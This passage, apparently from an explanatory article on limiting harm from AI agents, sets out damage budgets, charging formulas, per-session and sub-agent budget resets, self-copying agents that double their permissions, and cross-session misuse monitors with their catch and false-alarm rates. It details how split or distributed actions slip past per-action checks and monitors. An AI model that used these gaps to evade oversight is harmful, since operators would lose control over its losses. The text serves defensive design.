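| 1 refund of $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
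| 50 refunds of $100 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 refunds of $50 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 5,000 refunds of $1 | $5,000 | $40 | $1,000 |

A per-action limit stops the theft only if the thief asks for everything at once. A count cap stops a series of tiny refunds early but lets a single large one through. If the shop uses both, the thief can still take the $4,000 calculated earlier.

Splitting also helps the thief against the budget, but only up to a point. The budget blocks a single $5,000 refund but allows smaller refunds totaling at most $1,000, however the thief divides the money. Because the budget limits the theft without preventing it, the shop should set the budget at an amount it can afford to lose.

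### How the charging formula changes the result

The last column of the table depends on charging each refund exactly what it costs. Splitting transfers did not get around the simulated purchasing company's budget because that budget also charged in proportion to the amount transferred.

A designer may have good reasons to use another formula. One loss of $200,000 could close the shop, while a thousand losses of $200 spread over several years would not, so it seems sensible to give large losses more than proportional weight. But if the formula is applied to each action separately, a loss split across several actions gets a different total from the same loss caused by one action.

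| Charge for a loss of x dollars | 1 refund of $5,000 | 100 refunds of $50 | Effect of splitting on the total charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 25,000,000 | 250,000 | Falls to a hundredth |
| x | 5,000 | 5,000 | None |
| √x | 70.7 | 707 | Rises tenfold |

If the charge is xᵖ and the thief divides the loss into n equal parts, the total is

n × (x/n)ᵖ = n¹⁻ᵖ × xᵖ.

Splitting a harm into many small actions makes it count for less in total when p is above 1, because the formula is then convex, and for more when p is below 1, because it is then concave.

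When the charge is convex, splitting can make a budget useless. Suppose the shop charges x²/1,000 dollars against the budget for a refund of x dollars, so that one $1,000 refund uses up the whole $1,000 budget. A $50 refund uses only $2.50, so the agent can issue 400 of them and lose the shop $20,000.

A concave formula blocks this splitting but, like a tight cap on the number of actions, encourages bundling, because many refunds in one tool call use less of the budget than the same refunds made separately. It also makes ordinary work use too much of the budget, since an honest agent that pays 100 customers $50 each has no reason to combine the payments.

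Splitting a loss into equal parts leaves the total charge unchanged only if the charge is proportional to the loss. Let f(x) be the charge for a loss of x. If splitting into n equal parts never changes the total, then n × f(x/n) = f(x), so half the loss has half the charge, a third has a third, and so on. If the charge also never falls as the loss grows, f(x) must be a constant times x.

Small details in the software can break this neutrality. If the control rounds charges down to whole dollars, a 99-cent refund counts as zero. If it ignores losses below $5 to save time, any number of $4.99 refunds will pass. Rounding up is safer, although it makes many small actions count for more than one large action with the same total.

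### Charging for the rise in the total

Chen gives a way to keep a convex formula without rewarding splitting. Instead of applying the formula to each action, the control applies it to the running total and charges for the increase. Let E be the exposure so far, such as the dollars the agent has refunded today, and let Δ be what the next action would add. The charge is

Φ(E + Δ) − Φ(E),

where Φ is a function that starts at zero and never decreases. If the exposure goes from E₀ to E₁, then to E₂ and finally to Eₙ, the charges add up to

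[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + … + [Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(Eₙ₋₁)] = Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(E₀).

Each middle term is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. The total charge for a given increase in exposure is therefore the same however the increase is divided, which is Chen's no-splitting theorem.

The next table applies this to the theft of 100 refunds of $50, with Φ(E) = E²/1,000.

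| Refund | Total refunded before | Total refunded after | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $0 | $50 | $2.50 |
| 2nd | $50 | $100 | $7.50 |
| 20th | $950 | $1,000 | $97.50 |
| 100th | $4,950 | $5,000 | $497.50 |

The charge for all 100 refunds together would be $25,000, the same as for a single refund of $5,000. With a budget of $1,000, the control stops the agent after the 20th refund, when the loss is $1,000. The same formula allowed a loss of $20,000 when it was applied to each refund separately.

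If the shop tracks only one kind of exposure, the shape of Φ doesn't affect the final cap, because any limit on Φ(E) is also a limit on E. The shop could cap total refunds at $1,000 instead. The shape matters when the charge is also a price, as in Chen's design, where an insurer charges the company that runs the agent. It also matters when several kinds of exposure share one budget.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the control can observe the exposure, attribute it to the right boundary and update it before evaluating the next action. Stripe's totals can lag by 30 seconds, so they would not meet this condition. If 20 requests arrive before the first update, the control evaluates each as if it were the first and charges $2.50 for it.

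The second is that earlier actions affect the risk only through the total exposure, and that splitting cannot reset the outside conditions that also affect it. This fails if the order of actions matters. Turning off a backup and then deleting a table is worse than doing the same things in reverse order, which leaves a copy of the table. A running total of deletions and disabled backups is the same either way. Chen warns that an attacker may then be able to arrange the actions so that the charge falls below the true risk.

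Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem only ensures that splitting doesn't change the charge. If Φ is too low, the charge for a theft is too low however it is split. The theorem applies to exact charges, but Chen's control subtracts cautious estimates of them. If each estimate includes a safety margin of $1, splitting one refund into 100 raises the total margin from $1 to $100. The extra margin doesn't help a thief, but it reduces how much work an honest agent can do in small steps.

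The result applies only within a single boundary, so it doesn't stop an agent from starting a new total in another session or account. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) treats splitting within a boundary as solved and adds separate contract rules for splitting across boundaries.

### Finer steps in attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has a similar protection, based on the triangle inequality. The earlier result for two steps extends to any number. If Q₀ is the agent's ability to achieve a goal at the start and Qₙ its ability after n steps, then

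|Qₙ − Q₀| ≤ |Q₁ − Q₀| + |Q₂ − Q₁| + … + |Qₙ − Qₙ₋₁|.

The penalty adds up such terms over all auxiliary goals, so the inequality holds for the whole penalty too.

Suppose one auxiliary goal is to look up any past order, and the agent deletes old order records until its ability to do so falls from 1 to 0.4.

| How the agent gets from 1 to 0.4 | Changes | Sum | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
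| In one step | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| In six equal steps | 0.1 each | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| By deleting, restoring some records and deleting again | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A budget of 0.3 on the summed impact blocks the single deletion and stops the gradual one after three steps. A per-step threshold of 0.15 also blocks the single deletion but allows all six smaller ones. Both limits use the same measure of impact, but the threshold fails because it doesn't carry over any impact from earlier steps.

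The penalty still protects against harm split into many small actions if the agent subtracts it from its reward at each step and maximizes the total, because the penalties add up along with the rewards. A control that only checks whether each step's penalty is acceptable loses this protection.

The third row shows how AUP differs from Chen's formula. AUP also penalizes gains in ability, so restoring records adds to the agent's penalty. In Chen's formula, if exposure fell and rose again, the changes would cancel out. AUP is therefore stricter, but it also discourages an agent from repairing its own mistakes.

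The inequality holds only if the value of doing nothing at each step equals the value after the previous step. This requires the agent to compare outcomes at the same future date throughout. Otherwise the sum can leave out delayed damage, as with the vase dropped from a high-rise.

### Harm that exists only in combination

In all these examples, each action does some harm, so a control that adds up the harm will eventually detect it. The problem is harder when each action is harmless and only the combination does damage. Reading a customer's record is charged at $0 and sending an email at $1, so an agent that reads a medical detail and emails it to a stranger uses only $1 of its budget.

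*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes the simplest form of this problem, in which an agent with only one of two abilities cannot bring about a forbidden result, but an agent with both can. Checking each ability separately therefore cannot show that the combination is safe. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known about this effect, and presents the paper as applying it to AI agents.

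Steps that need several earlier results together are common in ordinary work. They appeared in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). These were normal dependencies between tools, so the figure does not measure how often combinations are dangerous. Spera works at the software company Minerva CQ, and the paper mentions a provisional patent on its methods.

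If someone has written down which abilities combine into which results, a program can check an agent quickly. It starts with the agent's abilities, adds everything they make possible, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the forbidden result is among them, the agent has too many abilities. Spera also proposes calculating in advance a list of minimal unsafe sets, which are combinations that become safe if any one member is missing. The list can be extremely long. If a harmful plan has 20 steps and there are two ways to carry out each, there are more than a million such sets. (Spera says that even testing whether one set belongs on the list is computationally hard, but the quick check can do it by leaving out each member in turn.)

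Writing the rules is harder, because someone has to think of each dangerous combination. Once they have, the simplest remedy is often to restrict the agent's permissions. If the shop's agent can read records but can email only the customer concerned, it cannot carry out any combination that requires emailing someone else.

A budget can also charge for a known combination. Chen's Φ may depend on several kinds of exposure at once. Let r be the number of records the agent has read and m the number of emails it has sent to outsiders, and let

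Φ(r, m) = $10 × r × m.

Reading 20 records adds no charge while m is zero. The first email to an outsider then adds a $200 charge because it completes the combination. The total charge is the same however the agent divides its work.

However, this formula makes mistakes because it ignores the order and content of actions. An agent that emails a supplier in the morning and reads 20 records in the afternoon also uses $200 of its budget, although it has leaked nothing. Tracing private data from the read to the email, as Yu and colleagues did, is more precise. Both methods still require a person to identify the danger beforehand.

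### A budget that accounts for combination

Statisticians faced the same problem when they published facts about groups of people. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer that receives regular counts of how many employees are getting prenatal care. No single count reveals anything about a particular person, but if the count rises from 12 to 13 on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that she is pregnant.

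With enough statistics, such inferences can cover a whole country. The National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020) describes how researchers inferred the location, sex, age, race and ethnicity of individuals in the 2010 U.S. census. They produced 308,745,538 "reconstructed records," one for everyone counted, although an inferred record may be wrong.

Early privacy rules mostly removed names and other identifiers, much as a per-action check removes obviously harmful actions. These rules failed because a combination of ordinary facts can identify someone. Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, limits how much all published answers together can reveal.

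It works by adding random noise to each answer. Let x and x′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the procedure that produces the noisy answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible answer y,

P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) = y].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any answer. If ε is 0, every answer is equally likely with either database, so the answer reveals nothing about that person. If ε is 0.1, the probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.105, and if ε is 1, by at most 2.72.

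Suppose the data owner publishes two answers with independent noise, one with ε₁ and one with ε₂. The probability of seeing both is the product of their separate probabilities, so the factors multiply:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The pair is therefore private with parameter ε₁ + ε₂. This rule, called basic composition, extends to any number of answers and covers anything someone could infer by combining them.

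In the prenatal-care example, suppose the employer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the new employee is pregnant and knows the status of everyone else. Each published count has an ε of 0.1. Together, the counts can multiply the odds of pregnancy by at most e^ε, where ε is their total.

| Counts published | Total ε | Highest probability the employer can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
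| 1 | 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 23.2% |
| 50 | 5 | 94.3% |

Fifty counts might reveal nearly everything, even though one reveals almost nothing. A data owner who wants to keep the probability below 25% can set a budget of 1 and stop after ten counts. OpenDP's *lecture 7 composition* describes a control that does this. Like the shop's impact budget, it keeps a running total, and it subtracts each count's ε from the budget. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), the ε values still add up this way when someone chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

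The protection makes the answers less accurate. One person can change a count by at most 1, and the standard method for a count typically adds noise of about 1.4/ε, or around 14 when ε is 0.1. That hides the change from 12 to 13, but it also makes the count useless to anyone who needs to know how many employees are getting care. A count of 10,000 would still be accurate to within a fraction of a percent. If the total ε stays at 1, publishing 100 counts instead of ten raises the typical error of each from 14 to 141.

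Steinke shows that basic composition cannot be improved in the worst case, but that the worst case is rare. In his example, it occurs only when the random noise in every answer falls on the same side, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten answers. If the data owner accepts a tiny probability that the limit fails, the noise can grow with the square root of the number of answers, so 100 answers need ten times as much noise as one, instead of 100 times.

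Large technology companies and the U.S. Census Bureau use differential privacy, and NIST, the U.S. standards agency, calls it relatively mature. For the 2020 census data used to draw voting districts, the Census Bureau (2021) set a total privacy budget (ε) of 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. It had raised the budget from that of an earlier, noisier version after feedback from users.

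The factor e^19.61 is about 330 million, so this limit guarantees very little on its own. The actual risk may be much lower, because ε describes the worst case. Still, the example shows that adding up a budget correctly doesn't make it strict.

### Why this is difficult for agents

Differential privacy can account for combinations because it counts only one kind of harm, a change in the probability of an answer due to one person's data. Any more specific inference has to come from those answers, so no one has to list the dangerous combinations. The limit holds whatever an attacker already knows, as the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) points out. Because the data owner adds the noise, the design of the procedure determines how much each answer counts toward the limit, and no one has to predict how people will use the answer.

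A tool-using agent lacks most of these advantages. Its actions can cause many kinds of harm, and their effects depend on systems and people that the control can't monitor. Adding noise is rarely an option either, because a refund sent to a random account is useless, whereas a customer count can be off by 14 and still be useful.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tried to carry the idea over to dangerous knowledge that someone might assemble from a chatbot's harmless answers. They measure leakage as the increase in a person's confidence in a forbidden answer, weighted by how confident the person ends up. If each reply leaks at most ε on average, they prove that k replies leak at most

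k × ε + a term for the dependence between replies.

The second term is zero only under special conditions, for example when the replies are independent given what the person already believes. Otherwise, two replies together may reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone, which is the problem the budget was meant to solve.

Their method limits ε by giving the real reply with some probability and an empty one otherwise. Suppose a reply could leak as much as 0.5, and the operator allows a total of 0.05 over ten questions. Even if the dependence term is zero, each reply may leak only 0.005, so the chatbot can answer only one question in 100. Its usefulness falls by the same proportion wherever the method applies, including for people with harmless reasons to ask. The operator also has to know the most that any reply could leak to anyone, which a program can't simply calculate as it can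 one person's effect on a count.

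## Adding up harm across sessions, accounts and agents

A running total stops a split theft only while the control keeps adding to the same total. If the total restarts, a thief gets the whole limit again, and so does an agent that keeps making the same mistake. Count caps and impact caps both have this weakness. If a limit of B starts afresh k times, the agent can use

B + B + … + B = k × B.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the shop's 40-action cap and $1,000 impact budget allow in a day if both limits restart.

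| Both limits restart with each new | Fresh totals in a day | Actions allowed | Loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 30 | 1,200 | $30,000 |
| Hour | 24 | 960 | $24,000 |
| Customer account | 5, all opened by one thief | 200 | $5,000 |
| Sub-agent | 8 | 320 | $8,000 |

The first row doesn't require a thief. An agent that misreads the refund policy will probably misread it in every conversation.

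Some budgets reset by accident. Docker's *Budget*, a manual page for the company's agent software, describes limits on money, tokens and working time that last for a whole session, however many messages the user sends. A new session starts with a fresh budget. The software keeps its counters only in memory, so restarting the server also resets them, even if the user then resumes a saved conversation. It checks the limits only between turns, so a run can exceed them by whatever the current turn uses. These flaws are small in a limit on computing costs but would matter more in a damage budget, because a single turn can delete a database, and the fault that caused the damage may also cause a crash that resets the counters.

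It makes more sense for all conversations to share the shop's $1,000 total than to divide it by the number of conversations the shop expects. Split across 30 conversations, the total would allow only $33 each, and the agent could not pay an ordinary $50 refund.

### Short and long windows

A daily or monthly limit restarts on purpose, because a shop that can afford to lose $1,000 today can usually afford it again later. Suppose the control allows a loss of at most L in any period of length W, counting back from each action as Cobo does. Over a longer time T, the agent can lose at most

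⌈T/W⌉ × L,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The first three limits in this table allow nearly the same loss per month.

| Limit | Largest loss in one hour | Largest loss in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $42 per hour | $42 | $30,240 |
| $1,000 per day | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| $30,000 per 30 days | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $1,000 per day and $5,000 per 30 days | $1,000 | $5,000 |

Short windows limit bursts and give people time to notice a problem. If they are too short, they block normal work. The hourly limit, for example, would refuse a single $50 refund. Short windows also do little against a slow campaign, since a thief who takes $300 a day never reaches the daily limit and has $9,000 after 30 days. The combination in the last row stops the same thief on the 17th day, so an operator who worries about both bursts and slow campaigns needs both windows.

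The long window can also block refunds to honest customers. If they receive $150 a day from the same budget, they and the thief together use up the $5,000 on the 12th day. Nobody can then get a refund for more than two weeks, until the oldest refunds drop out of the window. The shop would need a person to approve refunds in the meantime.

Some harms can't be undone, so limits on them should not reset after a fixed time window. A shop can replace lost money with next month's sales, but it can't make a leaked medical record private again. Its limit on disclosures should therefore cover the customer's whole history with the shop, much as a privacy budget covers every answer that a data owner publishes.

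### One budget for an agent and its helpers

Many agents hand parts of their work to sub-agents. In Docker's software, several agents can share one budget by naming it in their settings. In the manual's example, two agents may together spend up to $0.03 on one kind of work. Docker explains that if each agent had its own allowance, a run could spend N times the maximum by creating N sub-agents, and the limit would be useless for the runs that most need one.

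If all agents share a single budget, one faulty agent can use it all up, so Mohammadi nests the budgets of agent, workflow and company. Suppose the shop allows each agent $1,000, all refund work $3,000 and the whole shop $5,000. Ten refund agents have limits totaling $10,000, but together they can lose only $3,000, which leaves $2,000 for the rest of the shop. The inner limits can safely add up to more than the outer one because the outer one still applies.

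Agents that rewrite their own software create a less obvious kind of restart. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two new versions of itself. A control that checks each version separately finds nothing wrong with either and gives both the original permission. Together they can now spend 200. The researchers propose an external ledger that treats permission as something to pass on or divide, never to copy. Suppose the agent has already spent 70 of its 100 units:

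| Change to the agent | What happens to the budget |
|---|---|
| A new version replaces it | The new version can get at most the remaining 30, and the old one loses its permission in the same step |
| It divides into several versions | The versions share the 30 |
| The operator restores an earlier version | The restored version counts as a new agent, and the 70 stays spent |

The ledger has to activate the new version and shut down the old one in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps would leave two agents with the same budget. When an operator revokes a version's permission, every later version that depends on it loses permission too, including copies that were offline at the time.

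Zhu and Wang tested 32 cases in each of two implementations, and the ledger allowed or refused every request as intended. It also passed 16 crash simulations and 32 tests with competing requests. The prototype does not verify who is calling it, which a real system would have to do, and the ledger covers only actions that pass through its checkpoint.

### Progressive Risk Vesting

An operator who sets a shared budget still has to decide when to deduct from it. An agent might create ten helpers to look for a bug and use the work of only one. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a method called Progressive Risk Vesting, which deducts nothing for creating a helper that works in a sandbox, meaning an isolated environment where outside controls make the specified harm impossible. The method deducts from the budget when a helper asks to do something that could cause that harm, such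 as deploying code.

The budget is a probability. The operator defines what counts as a catastrophe and chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance that the agent and all its descendants cause one during a run. Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th risky action causes a catastrophe. Before that action, a control outside the agents sets a charge aᵢ such that

P(Hᵢ | everything known so far) ≤ aᵢ.

It approves the action only if the charge fits into what remains of δ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances, so

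P(any catastrophe) ≤ E[a₁ + a₂ + …] ≤ δ.

This holds however many helpers the agents create, and even if the helpers' failures are related. Once an action has started, the control keeps the charge whatever the outcome, and it charges again for a retry. It also charges for actions that a human has approved.

The agents do not need a central ledger if each parent can give away only what it has. A parent v with a budget of B_v, which spends s_v itself and gives B_u to each child u, must satisfy

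s_v + Σ over u of B_u ≤ B_v.

A parent with a 5% budget could spend 1%, give its two children 2% and 1%, and keep 1%.

Wang compared this method with one that charges for every helper at creation, using a simulation with a 5% budget and a charge of 1% per action. An agent generated several candidate solutions and used the one that looked best. Charging at creation limited it to five candidates, while charging for the action let it use 14, which improved its score by 5.75% after a deduction for the computing used. The size of this gain depends on invented settings, and it might have been smaller if charging at creation had included refunds for discarded helpers.

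The main difficulty is the condition on aᵢ. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmless, half have a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the control counts each one as the average risk, 1%, against a 5% budget. If the parent agent handles the harmless actions itself and passes on only the risky ones, every action that reaches the control has a 2% risk. The control would allow five of them, but if their failures are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 9.6%. The risk counted for an action must therefore reflect why the agent selected it, and Wang leaves open how to estimate that risk. A limit on probability also doesn't account for the size of the harm, so a catastrophe counts the same whether it costs the shop $200,000 or $2 million.

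Wang also calculates the risk without a budget, in a simplified model where each authorized agent fails independently. If each agent creates m candidates on average, and each candidate receives authority to act with probability s, then each agent has an average of R = m × s authorized children.

| R | Chance of a catastrophe if each agent has a 0.5% risk | If each agent has a 0.001% risk |
|---|---|---|
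| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | About 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When R is 0.6, the family of authorized agents stops growing at an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 members, so the total risk is about 2.5 times the risk of one agent. When R is above 1, the family may grow forever, in which case even a tiny risk per agent eventually produces a catastrophe and making each agent 500 times safer barely helps.

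These percentages are not forecasts, because real runs end and agents built on the same model tend to fail together. The calculation does support a rule of thumb that an agent creating three candidates at a time should give authority to fewer than one in three of them on average. A single run can still grow far larger than the average, so the budget is still needed. Nobody has yet tested the method on working agents.

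### Accounts under common control

An operator can know which helpers its agent created, but often cannot tell which of its customers are the same person. Chen's no-splitting theorem applies only within one boundary, which a contract might define by legal entity, time window, type of action and currency. To stop people from escaping it, Chen lists several rules that an insurer could write into the contract besides a rolling time window. Applied to the shop, they might work like this:

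| Rule | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Common control | All accounts that one person runs draw on the same budget |
| Related parties | A person's account and their company's account count together |
| Linked types of action | Refunds and gift cards draw on the same budget |
| Common currency | Refunds in euros count at their dollar value |
| Audits of labels | An auditor checks whether payments booked as shipping costs were really refunds |

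Banks in the United States already apply a rule of this kind to cash. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must total cash paid in and cash taken out separately, include all its domestic branches, and count deposits made at night or over a weekend toward the next business day. It must report any total above the threshold, so the rule works like an alarm, whereas a budget would refuse the transaction.

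Deciding who counts as the same person is the hard part. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 into a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 into an employer's account. If the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, it must report the combined $11,000.

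Separately incorporated companies with the same owner count as independent unless the bank finds otherwise. Signs that they are not independent include shared staff at a shared address and one company repeatedly paying another's expenses. FinCEN expects banks to judge this from information they obtain in the ordinary course of business, and says no single rule fits every case.

Because of the one-day window, two deposits of $9,900 on different days do not add up to a reportable total. Congress and the regulators closed this gap by banning transactions structured to evade the reports (eCFR, *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions*). According to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), banks therefore need systems that can detect such patterns across several days, with the amount of monitoring depending on the bank's risk.

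Establishing intent is harder than calculating a total. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of an examination manual from the US banking regulators, warns that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday has not necessarily done anything wrong. The bank should look at the customer's history before deciding.

The $10,000 threshold may change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering higher reporting thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

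Banks pair two controls, which is a useful precedent for agents. A fixed total covers everything the bank can attribute to one person in a day, and slower, less certain monitoring covers what the total misses. The rule requires banks to add up only what they know is connected, which keeps the total simple to calculate.

### Monitors that read across sessions

Several research groups have built the second kind of control for AI systems. Their monitors compare requests from different sessions or accounts to assess whether someone is pursuing a harmful goal in parts. Because they detect intent rather than measure damage, they can act before any loss occurs, but they don't limit the loss from a campaign they miss.

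One approach is to monitor each user's requests over time. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) first showed a monitor up to 100 of each user's most recent requests. This worked when many of those requests were harmful, but when few were, a suspicious request could drop out of view before the monitor saw the next suspicious one. They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model judge them together.

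The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama-3-70B's AUC rose from 0.71 when it judged each request alone to 0.86 when it also used the stored requests. The AUC of a smaller model they had trained for the task rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms still rose sharply when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic, and the method needs a stable account to link the history to.

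Real attackers have also divided work into small, innocent-looking tasks, as Anthropic reported in November 2025 after connecting evidence from separate agent sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor that looks for such connections while the work is in progress:

1. An ordinary monitor, which sees only the current conversation, scores each request for suspicion.
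2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and places it in a cluster with similar ones from any account.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries and adds up the highest scores.
4. If that sum or the new request's own score passes a threshold, a second language model reads the related entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

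The third step resembles a budget measured in suspicion. Most requests never reach the fourth step, so about 99% of traffic is almost as fast as with the ordinary monitor.

The researchers hid 50 simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

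| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-session | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the setting in the last row, the attackers took 25.4 harmful steps before detection by the researchers' measure, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor at a setting where it caught 68.3% of campaigns. That is about a third fewer, but 25 harmful steps can still do a lot of damage. In the shop, 25 wrong refunds of $100 would cost $2,500, more than twice the budget. The advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

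A monitor with more memory does not necessarily catch more attacks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that read one session at a time, one that read the complete log of all sessions, and one that kept only the 50 most informative fragments. On attacks visible only across sessions, the first two caught roughly half as many as they did on an easier set, while the third kept its detection rate. The complete log was short enough for the model to read in full, so the model apparently had trouble finding the relevant parts. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and models from a single company.

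Some systems try to link requests without relying on accounts. *TwinGate* (2026) looks for related requests in traffic that the service cannot trace to particular users. In its tests, a competing monitor that used a window of requests had a false-alarm rate above 10%, which the researchers consider practically unusable.

A monitor that scores well in such tests can also raise its alarms too late or too early. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* contains about 6,200 recorded runs and marks when the harm in a run begins and when the agent carries it out. The best monitors it tested had an AUC of 0.95 on harmful tasks that a user had divided into parts, but all 17 monitor set-ups were poor at raising the first alarm between those two points, which were typically about ten messages apart. An alarm before the first point interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong yet, and one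 after the second is too late to stop the harm. The tests covered single runs, so they don't address the problem of connecting accounts.

### The cost of linking people

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that defenses of this kind weaken when a service cannot link the accounts involved. A service could respond by requiring proof of identity, but Sun and colleagues note that this reduces access and privacy. People without the right documents may lose the service, and others may stop asking an AI system about their health or a legal problem if the provider can connect every question to their name.

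How much a control intrudes on privacy depends on what it has to store. A damage budget needs an identifier and a running total. The shop could total refunds by the receiving bank account or card, which it has to know anyway, without keeping what customers wrote. The cross-session monitor intrudes much more, because it stores suspicious conversations and shows them to a model alongside conversations from strangers. That may be reasonable for a company whose models can find serious flaws in software, but it is hard to justify for a shop that mainly wants to limit its refunds.

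Wrong links and false alarms also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Among 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 4.30% would refuse in about 1,170 harmless conversations, more than four times the number of harmful ones. The ordinary monitor would refuse in about 2,450 at the same detection rate. Reading across sessions therefore reduces this harm, but the total is still large. If false alarms struck at random, a person with 20 harmless conversations would have a 58% chance of at least one refusal. They probably fall more heavily on people whose work resembles an attack, such as security engineers.

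The response to an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. In the user-level method from 2025, the service denies all later requests from a flagged user, which is severe for someone flagged by mistake, who may have no way to correct the error. An operator with a damage budget can respond more mildly. When a monitor flags five accounts as possibly belonging to one person, the control can make them share a single $1,000 budget until someone has checked. A thief can then take at most $1,000 more across the five accounts. Five unrelated customers linked by mistake can still get ordinary refunds while the shared budget lasts, and a person can approve the rest.
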